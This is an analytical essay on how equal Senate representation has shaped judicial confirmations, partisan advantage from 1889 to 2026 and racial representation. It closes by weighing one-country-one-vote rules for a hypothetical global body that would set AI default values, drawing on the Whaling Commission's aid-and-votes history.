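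Clarence Thomas's confirmation is a reason not to rely too heavily on that example, because it shows that the opposing party can have enough seats to defeat a nominee and still not do it. Democrats held the Senate majority when he was confirmed, and 11 of them voted for him.

If Senate seats were based on population, Trump might not have filled the other two Court seats. Republicans refused to consider Merrick Garland, whom Obama nominated in 2016 for the seat Gorsuch later filled. They could do so because they held 54 Senate seats, though they represented less than half of the population. In a population-based Senate, Democrats might have controlled the schedule and confirmed Garland before Trump took office. Barrett joined the Court eight days before the 2020 election. If the Senate had rejected her, Trump would have had less than three months to find a replacement, and Joe Biden would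 probably have filled the seat.

The three justices' appointments also depended on Trump's victory in 2016, when he lost the popular vote. Small states have extra weight in presidential elections too, because each state gets one elector for each of its House seats and two for its senators. Trump carried 30 states and would still have won by about 246 to 190 without the two electors each state gets for its senators.

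Equal representation in the Senate was therefore one of several conditions for *Dobbs*, along with the 2016 presidential election result, the timing of three vacancies and the 2017 rule change. Under the old rule, Democrats had enough votes to filibuster all three of Trump's nominees. It still seems more likely than not that population-weighted voting would have put a different justice in at least one of the five seats, and one different vote would have changed the outcome. The effect of equal representation on any particular ruling is much less certain than its effect on the confirmation votes.

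### Should confirmations reflect majorities at all?

Courts are supposed to be able to rule against a majority, so the number of people represented by the senators who confirmed a judge may seem irrelevant. Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure in *Federalist* No. 78 as a barrier against oppression by legislatures. A judge who needed popular approval would struggle to protect an unpopular defendant, regardless of which senators had confirmed the judge.

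Zoffer and Grewal reply that the Constitution protects judges from politics once they are in office but leaves their selection to elected officials. Hamilton expected presidents to choose nominees carefully out of concern for their reputations. This answers the claim that confirmations were never meant to be political, but it doesn't show that minoritarian judges rule differently from other judges, which matters more for the effect on policy. If judges applied the law the same way regardless of who chose them, equal representation could change who sat on the bench without changing any rulings.

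Justices sometimes rule against the position of the administration that nominated them, as Gorsuch did when he wrote the 2020 decision protecting gay and transgender workers from discrimination. *Dobbs*, by contrast, was in line with the 2016 Republican platform, which had promised judges who would begin to reverse *Roe*. A September 2020 poll found 66 percent of adults opposed to overturning *Roe*.

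*Dobbs* also upheld a state law, so it returned the question of abortion to elected legislatures. Many states where most people supported abortion rights kept abortion legal. Opposition to the ruling in national polls does not mean the resulting law is unpopular in every state.

Political scientists once found that the Supreme Court's decisions followed public opinion fairly closely, partly because retirements let each new president and Senate choose some of the justices. Zoffer and Grewal argue that minoritarian confirmations will weaken this link. That is plausible, but some of the research they cite suggests that the link began to weaken after 1981, when there were hardly any minoritarian judges, so something else must have started the decline.

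### Judges who outlast the Senate that chose them

Federal judges serve until they die, retire, or are impeached by a House majority and convicted by two-thirds of the Senate. The Republican Senate majority that confirmed Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett ended in January 2021, and all three are still on the Supreme Court. If Barrett serves for 35 years, as Thomas has, she will leave in 2055.

A later majority can't undo a judge's confirmation the way it can repeal a law such as the 2017 tax cut. Congress could dilute the judge's influence by creating more judgeships, but opponents could filibuster the bill.

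In December 2026, Trump reached 300 confirmed judges across his two terms, according to Political Wire's *How Trump’s 300 Judges ‘Cement His Legacy’* (2026). The Senate confirmed the 300th, 35-year-old Jesus Osete, on a party-line vote, according to Global Rift's *Trump Has 300 Judges. The Senate Is Still Confirming More* (2026). Republicans keep their majority until January 3. Political Wire's *Republicans Hurry to Lock in Trump’s Judges* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that such judges could strike down Democratic policies in 2028 and beyond.

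From January, Trump's nominees will need at least six Democratic votes, plus Vance's tie-breaking vote, and Democrats will decide which nominees come to the floor. Democrats can block the confirmation of more minoritarian judges, but they can't remove the existing ones.

Judges can also prolong the effect beyond their own careers by timing their departures. Domenico replaced Timothy Tymkovich, for whom he had clerked and who arranged to leave full-time service once the Senate confirmed his successor. This works only if judges cooperate. Alito told people close to him after the November election that he did not intend to retire immediately, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (2026). Republicans may therefore have missed their chance to give his seat to a younger conservative.

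## Which party and which voters the equal seats have favored, 1889 to 2026

Republicans confirmed most of the minoritarian judges because they have lately won more of the smaller states. How long that advantage lasts depends on how small states vote, which has changed before, and on which small states exist. Six western states joined the Union between November 1889 and July 1890. Together they had 12 senators and about 1.2 million people, less than 2 percent of the country, while New York had two senators and six million people.

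### The six states of 1889 and 1890

Both parties campaigned for new western states in 1888, but different ones. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (1999), in *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States*, describe the bargain that followed. Republicans won the election, and in the last months of the old Congress a Democratic House and president agreed with a Republican Senate to admit North Dakota, South Dakota, Washington and Montana. Democrats had given up on winning the first three but still hoped for Montana. They also wanted New Mexico, which Republicans kept out. In 1890 Republicans controlled both chambers and admitted Idaho and Wyoming on party-line votes. All but two Democrats left the House floor before the final vote on Idaho, hoping to leave too few members for a valid vote.

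Washington Monthly says Republicans celebrated their victory by making Dakota two states, which produced four senators instead of two. The extra senators were probably the motive, but Democrats also agreed to the deal.

| State | Population, 1890 | First senators | Party carrying the state for president, 1896 | Senators, January 2013 | Senators, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 357,000 | 2 Republicans | Democratic | 2 Democrats | 2 Democrats |
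| South Dakota | 349,000 | 2 Republicans | Democratic | 1 of each | 2 Republicans |
| North Dakota | 191,000 | 2 Republicans | Republican | 1 of each | 2 Republicans |
| Montana | 143,000 | 2 Republicans | Democratic | 2 Democrats | 2 Republicans |
| Idaho | 89,000 | 2 Republicans | Democratic | 2 Republicans | 2 Republicans |
| Wyoming | 63,000 | 2 Republicans | Democratic | 2 Republicans | 2 Republicans |

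The new senators raised the Republican majority from 39–37 to 51–37. After the 1890 elections, Republicans held 47 seats, Democrats 39 and the Populists, a farmers' party, 2. Without the six new states, Republicans would have had 36 seats, Democrats 39 and Populists 1, so Democrats would have had a majority.

By custom, a territory needed enough people for one House seat to become a state, which at the time meant about 150,000. Montana, Idaho and Wyoming fell short. If Congress had made only those three wait, Republicans would have held exactly half the Senate in 1891, and a Republican vice president could have broken ties.

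The political scientists Charles Stewart and Barry Weingast made a broader version of this argument in 1992. As McCarty and colleagues summarize it, Republicans selectively admitted 11 states between 1861 and 1890 so that they could use the Senate to protect their policies even if they lost the House and the presidency. In Stewart and Weingast's alternative history, where each territory waited until it met the customary population, Democrats controlled the Senate more often in the 1880s and 1890s. Nevada, admitted in 1864, would have waited until 1970. Its two seats provided the whole Republican margin in the Senate in 1887–89, when Democrats held the House and the presidency.

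But the western senators did not always vote as the party had hoped. In 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of congressional elections, mainly to protect Black voters in the South. In January 1891, Republicans from silver-mining states, including Nevada and Colorado, joined Democrats in setting it aside because they cared more about a bill to coin silver. Congress passed no new law to protect Black voters until 1957.

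McCarty and colleagues find a similar split on economic policy. Western Republicans supported high tariffs as strongly as eastern ones did, but after 1880 they were much less willing to keep the currency tied to gold. McCarty and colleagues conclude that the Republican policy of admitting new states moved the Senate toward the Democratic position on money. In 1896, five of the six new states voted for William Jennings Bryan, the Democrat who campaigned for silver.

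The boundaries of these states have lasted much longer than the party advantage that led Congress to draw them. By 2013 each party held six of the states' 12 Senate seats, and Republicans will hold ten in 2027. Washington now has more people than the average state, so it is slightly under-represented.

### The incentive to create small states

A new state with few people gets one vote among hundreds in the House but two in the much smaller Senate. In the nineteenth century, new states usually entered the Union with more senators than House members. A party therefore gains more from two small states that support it than from one large one.

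The terms for admitting Texas in 1845 let it divide into as many as five states, which would have had ten senators. Supporters of slavery stood to gain from this, but many Texans opposed a division, partly because they feared that a new state in the southwest would ban slavery. Arizona's voters later rejected a plan to join New Mexico as a single state. Rivalry between the two territories seems to have been the main reason, but staying separate also gave their residents four senators instead of two.

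Parties have often misjudged which states would help them. Democrats supported statehood for Utah for years, but it then elected two Republican senators. The Constitution prevents Congress from taking a state's seats away after admission.

Statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico raises the same issue today. Outside the Beltway's *The Senate's Rural Skew* quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who put the Senate's Republican lean at 6.6 points. He estimated that the lean would fall to 4.5 points if both were admitted and voted solidly Democratic, and to 2.5 if California were also divided into three Democratic-leaning states. Democrats could not be sure of Puerto Rico's votes, and Republicans could create states of their own when they next controlled Congress.

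### A tilt that has changed sides

A simple measure of the tilt is the percentage of seats a party holds minus the percentage of the population its senators represent. The table gives the tilt toward Republicans, so a negative number means equal seats favored Democrats. The last four rows are averages calculated from the election results below.

| Period | Tilt toward Republicans, in percentage points |
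|---|---|
| 1895–97 | about 9 |
| 1957–58 | −3.5 |
| Elections of 1990–98 | 5.4 |
| Elections of 2000–08 | 5.7 |
| Elections of 2010–18 | 5.2 |
| Elections of 2020–26 | 7.0 |

In 1895–97, Republicans ran the Senate with 44 of its 90 seats while representing roughly 40 percent of the population, the lowest share Evans finds for a majority party in the chamber's history. According to *Great Conspiracies, Stealing Seats, and Anarchy*, the Senate was the most dependable base of Republican power in those years because the party controlled small or sparsely populated states in New England and the West.

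In the late 1950s Democrats had the advantage. Drutman calculates that Republicans represented 52.5 percent of Americans in 1957–58 but held only 47 of the 96 seats, including both from New York and both from California. Democrats last held a majority while representing a minority of the population in that decade. Equal representation has favored Republicans by about five points since 1981.

Evans finds the same reversal in roll calls where the side with more senators represented fewer people. Until the late 1960s, Democrats were generally more likely than Republicans to be on that side. Republicans have been more likely since then, and the difference has been large since the mid-1990s.

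Other methods give different dates for the Republican advantage. *Senate Apportionment* (1997) compares actual election results with hypothetical ones that hold state population constant, and finds that equal seats helped Republicans from the mid-1970s until just before the 1994 election. The population measure still shows a 4.3-point Republican tilt in 1994. *Partisan Bias in U.S. Congressional Elections, 1952-1996* (Brunell 1999) finds that the Senate favored Republicans throughout those years, because of both unequal state populations and the way each party's voters were spread among states. The House had a different bias, mainly related to turnout, that favored Democrats.

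Evans compared changes from one Congress to the next and found that senators representing fewer people won a larger share of Senate votes when the majority party represented less of the population and when votes were closer. That share had no significant link to inequality in state populations, which grew over most of American history.

### Seats, people and votes since 1990

The table combines *Senate Popular Vote and Proportion of Population Represented by Party 1990-2026* with the earliest rows of an older version, *U.S. Senate Popular Vote and Proportion of 50-State Population Represented*. Only about a third of senators face election at a time, so the vote column adds up three elections to cover every seat. Each pair of figures lists Democrats and their independent allies first.

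| Election | Seats | Population represented | Votes over three elections | Tilt toward Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 56–44 | 59.4%–40.6% | Not given | 3.4 |
| 1992 | 57–43 | 66.0%–34.0% | Not given | 9.0 |
| 1994 | 48–52 | 52.3%–47.7% | 48.5%–47.9% | 4.3 |
| 1996 | 45–55 | 49.7%–50.3% | 48.2%–48.0% | 4.7 |
| 1998 | 45–55 | 50.5%–49.5% | 47.7%–49.4% | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 50–50 | 58.0%–42.0% | 48.8%–48.1% | 8.0 |
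| 2002 | 49–51 | 55.2%–44.8% | 48.4%–48.3% | 6.2 |
| 2004 | 45–55 | 50.5%–49.5% | 48.9%–47.7% | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 51–49 | 56.8%–43.2% | 51.3%–45.8% | 5.8 |
| 2008 | 59–41 | 62.1%–37.9% | 52.5%–44.7% | 3.1 |
| 2010 | 53–47 | 56.3%–43.7% | 50.8%–46.1% | 3.3 |
| 2012 | 55–45 | 58.2%–41.8% | 51.6%–45.3% | 3.2 |
| 2014 | 46–54 | 53.3%–46.7% | 50.1%–46.8% | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 48–52 | 55.3%–44.7% | 50.7%–44.1% | 7.3 |
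| 2018 | 47–53 | 52.0%–48.0% | 50.3%–42.6% | 5.0 |
| 2020 | 50–50 | 56.5%–43.5% | 50.3%–43.3% | 6.5 |
| 2022 | 51–49 | 57.9%–42.1% | 50.4%–45.5% | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 47–53 | 53.5%–46.5% | 49.3%–48.6% | 6.5 |
| 2026 | 56–44 | 63.9%–36.1% | 51.5%–46.6% | 7.9 |

Equal seats favored Republicans after all 19 elections. The party won control in ten of them, counting 2000, when the incoming Republican vice president could break ties. In eight of those ten, Democrats both represented more people and had received more votes. The exceptions were 1996, when Republicans narrowly represented a majority, and 1998, when they led in votes. Political Wire's *Democrats Have Won the Senate Popular Vote for Decades* (2023) quotes the elections writer Stephen Wolf, who likewise says Republicans last led on either measure in 1998.

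The vote totals exaggerate the Democratic lead in some years because California lets two candidates from the same party run against each other in November. Both Senate candidates there were Democrats in 2016 and 2018, so Republicans got no votes in those races. California made up 12.1 percent of the population in the 2018 total. If a third of its voters had chosen a Republican that year, most or all of the Democrats' 7.7-point lead would have disappeared.

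The tilt can also jump because of one large state. Democrats gained only one seat overall in 1992, but the share of the population they represented rose by 6.6 points, mostly because they took a Republican seat in California. This is a good reason to average the tilt over several elections.

### Two measures of the 2026 result

Democrats' ninth and last gain in November 2026 was Alaska, according to Outside the Beltway's *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (November 18, 2026). The population figure in the table matches the July 2025 census estimates, under which the 56 Democratic senators represent 218.0 million of the 50 states' 341.1 million people, or 63.9 percent. But Democrats won only 51.5 percent of the votes from 2022 to 2026.

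| | After 2024 | After 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share of votes over three elections | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Change from votes to population | +4.2 points | +12.4 points |
| Population represented by Democrats | 53.5% | 63.9% |
| Change from population to seats | −6.5 points | −7.9 points |
| Democratic share of seats | 47% | 56% |

Counting population instead of votes changes the result mostly because elections are winner-take-all. In Mississippi, Scott Colom led by 48.95 percent to 48.94 with 96 percent of ballots counted, according to Stanton and Bickerton's *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (2026), and he went on to win. His win moved half of Mississippi's population, about 1.5 million people, from the Republican total to the Democratic one, though the voters had divided almost evenly. Differences in turnout and votes for other parties also account for some of the change.

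Because states differ in population, the Democrats' share of seats was 7.9 points lower than the share of the population they represented, a difference of about eight seats. If the two shares had matched, Democrats would have had 64 seats, enough to end a filibuster without any Republican votes.

The vote total therefore better measures how much support each party had, while the population each party's senators represent better isolates the effect of giving every state two senators. Neither measure alone shows whether the result was fair to the parties. In 2026 the equal seats partly canceled the Democrats' gain from winner-take-all elections, leaving their share of seats closer to their share of votes.

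The tilt rose in 2026 mainly because of Texas. If Republicans had kept their seat there, they would have held 45 seats with 40.7 percent of the population, a tilt of only 4.3 points.

### What the 2026 election changed

From January, Democrats will hold both Senate seats in 23 states and Republicans will hold both in 17, while the other ten states will have one senator from each party (DeSilver, 2026, *Democratic Wave Leads to More Split Senate Delegations*). The new Congress will be the first since 2013 with more all-Democratic states than all-Republican ones.

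The Democratic majority depends on states that usually prefer Republicans. *The New Shape of the Senate* (Kondik 2026) counts 18 Democratic senators from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, and no Republicans from states that Kamala Harris won. Eight of the 18 represent states that Trump won all three times he ran.

Trump won 31 states in 2024, so Republicans would hold 62 Senate seats if every seat followed the presidential vote, as The Liberal Patriot's *Democrats' Tricky Path to Winning* (2025) notes. Wake Up To Politics' *Senate Democrats Keep Getting Lucky* reports that a model by the election analysts at Split Ticket, which accounted for the political conditions of each race but assumed generic candidates, gave Republicans 58 seats when they held 53. Democrats had already been doing better than the map would suggest, so the 2026 result is weak evidence that the map has changed.

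The last comparable Democratic majority, 55 seats after the 2012 election, included 12 senators from states that Mitt Romney had carried. Democrats lost nine seats in 2014, many of them in smaller states such as Alaska, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia. The share of the population they represented fell by only 4.9 points, so the tilt toward Republicans rose from 3.2 points to 7.3.

Six-year terms will delay any similar reversal. Eight of the nine new Democratic seats are not up for regular election again until 2032, while the Ohio seat is up in 2028. Kondik thinks Republicans probably need to regain a seat in Arizona or Georgia to win back the Senate in 2028 or 2030. Both states had two Republican senators in 2012 and now have two Democrats. Neither state is small, so their shift to Democrats did little to reduce the Republican advantage in less populous states.

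A lasting change in the tilt would require small states to move toward Democrats relative to large ones, as they did between the 1890s and the 1950s. A national swing that moved all states equally would leave the difference between small and large states in place.

### Black and Hispanic Americans

Equal seats also give racial groups different amounts of representation, because the groups are distributed differently across the states. The journalist David Leonhardt, cited by Gould and colleagues, calculated in 2018 that the average Black American had 75 percent as much Senate representation as the average white American, and the average Hispanic American had 55 percent as much.

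The table updates this by dividing a group's average share of a state's population, counting all 50 states equally, by its share of the 50 states' combined population. The result is the group's senators per million people relative to the national average. The figures are approximate, come from the 2020 census, and count only non-Hispanic people as Black or white.

| Group | Average share of a state's population | Share of the 50 states combined | Representation relative to white Americans |
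|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65.8% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Black | 10.1% | 12.0% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 18.7% | 59% |

The new Hispanic figure may differ from the old one because of the method as much as because of any real change. Including Puerto Rico, whose residents are nearly all Hispanic and have no senators, would lower the Hispanic figure to about 56 percent.

Hispanic Americans have the least representation because so many live in California, Texas, Florida and New York. Johnson and Miller calculate that the 12 largest states contain 75.4 percent of Hispanic Americans and 64.3 percent of Black Americans. A larger share of Black Americans live in mid-sized or smaller southern states, such as Louisiana and Mississippi.

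Equal representation also gives city residents less weight in the Senate. Under Johnson and Miller's reapportionment, which leaves every state at least one seat, the more metropolitan half of the states would go from 50 seats to 68. The half with the largest Black population shares would go to 61, and the half with the largest Latino shares to 60.

Lower representation alone does not show that a group gets less of what it wants. But Evans cites research finding that small-state senators have been less supportive of policies favored by major civil rights groups, which suggests that the difference in representation has had some effect on policy. Civil rights was also among the ten issues where reweighting changed the vote totals most in Johnson and Miller's recount.

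Extra Senate representation may not help a group that is a minority within its state. Mississippi's population is about 36 percent Black, the largest share of any state, and its residents have more than twice the average Senate representation. Most of its Black voters support Democrats, but both of its senators have been Republicans since 1989, and this will remain so until Colom takes office in January.

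## Equal votes for countries in a global body on AI values

Suppose a global body chose the default values of widely used AI systems, and each country had one vote. Default values determine what a system does when neither the user nor the business offering it has asked for something else. They might determine whether a chatbot gives an opinion on abortion, how it describes a disputed border, or whether it puts a young adult's wishes ahead of their parents'.

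The companies that develop AI systems now choose these defaults, within the laws of the countries where they operate. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can set rules for AI companies. The Dialogue next meets in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

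### How unequal the votes would be

The obvious model is the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member countries has one vote. The table compares the Assembly with the Senate, using 2026 populations from Worldometer's *Population by country* and the world total of 8.3 billion from INED's *All countries*. Both sources rely on UN projections.

| | U.S. Senate | One vote per UN member |
|---|---|---|
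| Largest and smallest members | California and Wyoming | India and Tuvalu |
| Difference in representation per resident | 67 to 1 | About 157,700 to 1 |
| Members with fewer people than the average member | 33 of 50 | About 156 of 193 |
| Largest members that contain just over half the people | 9 states, with 18% of the votes | 7 countries, with 3.6% of the votes |
| Smallest population that can win a simple majority | 16.8% | 3.4% |
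| Smallest population that can reach the supermajority | 24.1% (60 votes of 100) | 8.8% (two-thirds) |
| Smallest population that can block the supermajority | 10.7% | 0.9% |

The 97 smallest members, enough for a simple majority, together have about 285 million people, slightly fewer than Indonesia. The 65 smallest could block a two-thirds vote with 78 million people, fewer than Germany has. As in the Senate, these are extreme cases, not likely coalitions. The 65 largest members could also block a two-thirds vote, and they represent 91 percent of the world's people.

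A two-thirds rule would protect large countries less than the 60-vote rule protects large states. Evans found no case in which a Senate supermajority ended debate while representing a minority of the population. In a body of countries, a two-thirds majority could easily represent a minority of the world's people. The seven largest members contain 51 percent of them, so if all seven opposed a measure, the other 186 could pass it while representing a minority.

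Some people would have no vote in such a body, just as residents of Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico have no vote in the Senate. For example, Taiwan's 23 million people would be left out if only UN members could vote.

### Which of the Senate's effects could recur

Small states gain most clearly when Congress divides money that it can direct to particular states. A global body that only wrote rules for AI systems would have nothing comparable to divide, so small countries would gain in this way only if the body also controlled money or computing power. That is plausible, since participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems, to give countries a basic level of computing power.

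If such a scheme had 193,000 chips and gave each country 1,000, Tuvalu would have one for every nine residents and India one for every 1.5 million. Dividing them by population would give India about 34,000 and Tuvalu a fifth of a chip, which is too little to use. Some minimum would therefore make sense, for the same reason that a small state needs some minimum capacity to respond to emergencies. Regional pools reduce the problem because small countries can share equipment that none of them could use fully alone.

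The power to draft proposals would matter too. Much of the small-state advantage in earmarks seems to come from it, and small countries would have plenty of it if the body chose its chairs without regard to population. The second Global Dialogue has two chairs, one from South Korea, which has 52 million people, and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has 47,000. The chairs have to hold talks among governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance, so Saint Kitts and Nevis will help decide what the other countries discuss.

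Equal votes would have an effect like the one on American courts only if the body appointed people with long terms and real authority, such as the power to decide what a disputed default means, and if the votes on them were close and divided small countries from large ones. The UN's AI panel doesn't meet these conditions. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and assess research, and the Secretary-General recommended all of them as a single list. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

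Weighting by population could not have reversed that vote. The two opponents have a combined population of 356 million, and any 117 of the other members together have more than 500 million. The lopsided result is also weak evidence of how the Assembly would vote on a question of values, since it was only deciding whether to appoint a group of experts.

For a blocking rule, the main question is what happens when the body fails to agree. If it had not yet adopted a default on some subject, a blocked proposal would leave the choice with companies, so 65 small countries could keep the body from acting but could not impose a default of their own. Once the body had adopted one, the same 65 countries could prevent its repeal. The first decision on each subject would then be much harder to change than to make, particularly if circumstances or opinions changed afterward. (A body could avoid this by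 making its defaults expire, as many laws do.)

The UN General Assembly has no second chamber like the House, where seats are based on population. In a global body on AI values that copied the Assembly, small countries that formed a majority could pass a measure on their own. Small-state senators can't do this, because a bill must also pass the House.

The founders could add a population condition like the one Gould and colleagues proposed for ending Senate debate. A measure would then need the support of a majority of countries and of governments representing a majority of people. The seven largest countries could together block any measure, and India and China could do so with governments representing another 15 percent of the world's population. The condition would remove the risk of rule by a small minority, but it would give India and China a great deal of power over defaults for everyone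 else.

Even without such a rule, large countries could check the body informally by refusing to take part. The United States called the UN panel and Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." A default adopted over the objections of the countries where AI companies are based might have little effect on those companies' products. Large US states don't have this check, because a state like California has to obey federal laws even if its senators opposed them.

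### Votes and aid in the Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission is a useful example because it gives each member one vote and deals with a question that many people consider moral. No member has a veto, but major decisions need a supermajority. Any country can join for a modest fee, and the commission's decisions bind its members.

Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, describes how the membership of the International Whaling Commission changed. Within three years of its founding in 1948, the commission had ten members, all whaling countries. Between 1976 and 1982 many wealthy countries with no whaling industry joined, and the commission then voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in 1986. In 1990 it extended the moratorium indefinitely. Membership grew from 40 to 70 countries between 1991 and 2006, and the pro-whaling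 side gained most. By 2006 there were landlocked members on both sides, such as Mali and Mongolia for whaling and Switzerland and Luxembourg against.

Critics have long accused Japan of using foreign aid to recruit supporters on whaling. This is hard to prove, because a donor may prefer to help countries that already agree with it, and aid might rise or fall for unrelated reasons.

Dippel dealt with this by comparing donors on opposite sides of the dispute. Japan led the pro-whaling bloc throughout the years he studied, while Britain, France and the United States opposed it. Of 163 proposals, Britain voted with Japan on four, and the United States did so on two. When a country that received aid joined the pro-whaling bloc, he checked whether its aid from Japan changed differently from its aid from the other three. A general change in the country's needs should have affected aid from all four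 donors in much the same way.

Japanese aid rose by about $9 per resident in the first year after a country joined the pro-whaling bloc and by another $9 in the second, and then stayed about $18 higher. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by about $15 per resident in the first year and ended up around $19 lower, so joining the bloc does not appear to have increased a country's aid overall.

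The timing supports the claim that Japan rewarded votes, because its aid changed only after a country had joined. The evidence that the other donors punished countries for their votes is weaker, because aid from those donors was often falling before the countries joined. Some countries may therefore have turned to Japan because they had already lost support elsewhere. Dippel finds some sign of punishment beyond that earlier decline but can't fully separate the two effects. When he replicated two previous studies that had looked only at Japanese aid, their results disappeared once he gave each recipient country its own baseline.

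As with highway money, a small member's vote costs little to win. At $18 per resident, extra aid would cost about $1.2 million a year for Dominica, which has 66,000 people, and $26.6 billion a year for India. Dippel's estimate is an average across recipients, so it doesn't give the price of any particular country's vote, but the difference is large enough to explain why a donor would start with small countries.

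A coalition in an international body can also add votes by recruiting new members, which has no close equivalent in the Senate today. Republicans had to turn territories into states to add Senate seats in 1889 and 1890, whereas a country that wants more allies in the Whaling Commission only has to persuade existing governments to join. A body on AI values would be most vulnerable to this if it began with a few dozen members and admitted others later. If nearly all countries joined at the start, few would be left to recruit, though donors could still try to win over members.

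Buying votes normally requires knowing how countries voted, and votes in the commission are public. Japan proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006, which seems odd for a country accused of paying for support. It did so possibly because small countries feared losing American, British or French aid more than Japan feared that they would break a promise. A secret ballot on AI values could protect governments from such pressure, but it would also hide their votes from their own residents.

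The moratorium also shows that a supermajority rule can make a decision hard to reverse. The pro-whaling bloc grew for 15 years without gaining enough votes to lift it. Votes on contentious questions effectively stopped in 2007. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling, so the moratorium lasted but no longer bound the country that objected to it most.

Earlier research found that elected members of the UN Security Council also receive more American aid, and more loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, while they sit on the council. Dippel points out that this could be a reward for prominence, since most council votes he had data on were unanimous. *The Dirty Work-Hypothesis* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2019) used voting records from 1960 to 2015 and found that American allies received more aid when they voted with the United States. The council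 is a less direct comparison than the Whaling Commission because the council's five permanent members have vetoes.

### Would small countries choose different values?

As in the Senate, equal votes change the outcome only if members' populations are related to how they vote. On most questions, that would depend heavily on how India and China voted, because they have 35 percent of the world's people but would have 1 percent of the votes.

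Suppose a survey asks whether AI systems should avoid criticizing religion, and 60 percent of people in India and China say yes, compared with 45 percent in every other country. Just over 50 percent of the world's people would then say yes, but the average across countries would be 45 percent. If India and China differ from everyone else by ten percentage points, weighting by person instead of by country changes the result by about 3.4 points. If California differed from the other states by ten points, weighting by person instead of by state would change the American result by about one point.

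But India and China might disagree. If one was 20 points above the rest of the world and the other 20 points below, their effects would almost cancel out. Even a body with extremely unequal representation would then reach about the same answer as a global referendum, at least on that question.

The whaling votes provide a real moral dispute on which to compare the two weightings. Dippel counts a country as pro-whaling in a given year if it voted with Japan more than 75 percent of the time, and anti-whaling if it did so less than 25 percent of the time. The table applies this rule to his 2006 data and uses current populations.

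| Members in 2006 | Pro-whaling countries | Anti-whaling countries | People in pro-whaling countries | People in anti-whaling countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not receive aid | 3 | 21 | 128 million | 806 million |
| Received aid | At least 21 | 10 | About 330 million | About 2 billion |

The pro-whaling side had more than 40 percent of the countries but only about 14 percent of the people. Much of this gap is due to India, which opposed whaling. China sided with Japan half the time, so it counts for neither side. If China had been in the pro-whaling bloc, the bloc would have had about 40 percent of the people, and most of the gap would have disappeared.

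Among the members that did not receive aid, the pro-whaling side's share of countries was almost the same as its share of people. Japan, Norway and Iceland made up 13 percent of those countries and 14 percent of their people, and very small countries such as Monaco, San Marino and Luxembourg voted with the United States. The whole gap between the two shares came from the aid recipients, where the pro-whaling side had about two-thirds of the countries and 14 percent of the people. Being small does not seem to make a country favor whaling. Recruitment probably explains part of the relationship between size and votes, although some island countries may have sincerely agreed with Japan about using marine resources.

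Small states lean Republican in the Senate because of how their residents vote. In a global body, however, small and large countries could vote differently even on questions where their people think alike, if donors cared enough about the result.

A survey would be a better test of whether people's values differ with the size of their country than votes by governments, which don't measure public opinion. The survey would need to include many small countries, because they would hold a large share of the votes in the global body, but cross-national surveys seldom cover them.

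Recent research on AI and values gives a reason to consider differences within countries as well. *DVMap* (2026), a paper on matching AI systems to the values of different groups, analyzes the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, family and other subjects. It finds that religion, income or occupation predicts some values much better than country does. On nearly half of the questions, Americans' answers were at least as mixed as a roughly 50–30–20 split among three options.

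*DVMap*'s results matter for weighting votes by country or by person, though the paper does not compare the two. If people differ mainly by religion or income, a single national vote hides most of the disagreement within a country, whether countries are weighted equally or by population. A devout farmer in Brazil might have more in common with one in Kenya than with an engineer in São Paulo, yet the farmer and the engineer would be represented by the same national vote. Giving Brazil more votes would not help the farmer if its government always took the engineer's side.

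Political alliances may also weaken any link between size and votes. When the General Assembly voted on the AI panel, Uruguay, with 3.4 million people, spoke for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that includes India and many small island countries. Wealthy countries range in size from the United States to Luxembourg. A vote that split developing countries from wealthy ones would therefore not necessarily split small countries from large ones. The equivalent in the Senate would be Wyoming and California usually voting together.

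### Where the comparison breaks down

Counting a whole population behind its representative's vote ignores residents who disagree, and this problem is worse for countries than for US states. Wyoming's voters choose their senators and can replace them, but many governments took power without a free election, and even elected ones usually appoint their UN ambassadors without asking voters. Weighting countries' votes by population would therefore not give each person a vote. China's government, for example, would have the weight of 1.4 billion people on questions that many of them cannot discuss freely.

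Countries also differ from each other more than states do. Residents of Wyoming and California share a constitution, national parties and, mostly, a language, so a proposal that loses in one state usually has many supporters there. Countries differ in religion, law and family life, and some are military adversaries. These differences could make disputes over values more frequent and intense than in the Senate. But it's still unclear which side small countries would take, since Tuvalu and Liechtenstein differ from each other at least as much as either differs from a large country.

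A default value can't be divided among countries the way a highway budget can be divided among states. If a body chose one answer to whether AI systems may help users criticize their governments, it could not give small countries a larger share of that answer per resident. Any money would come from outside the body, as in the whaling dispute, where countries could not divide the moratorium but could receive aid from those who cared about it. The result could be worse than a small-state advantage in spending, because the aid would go to one country while the default it helped buy would apply to everyone.

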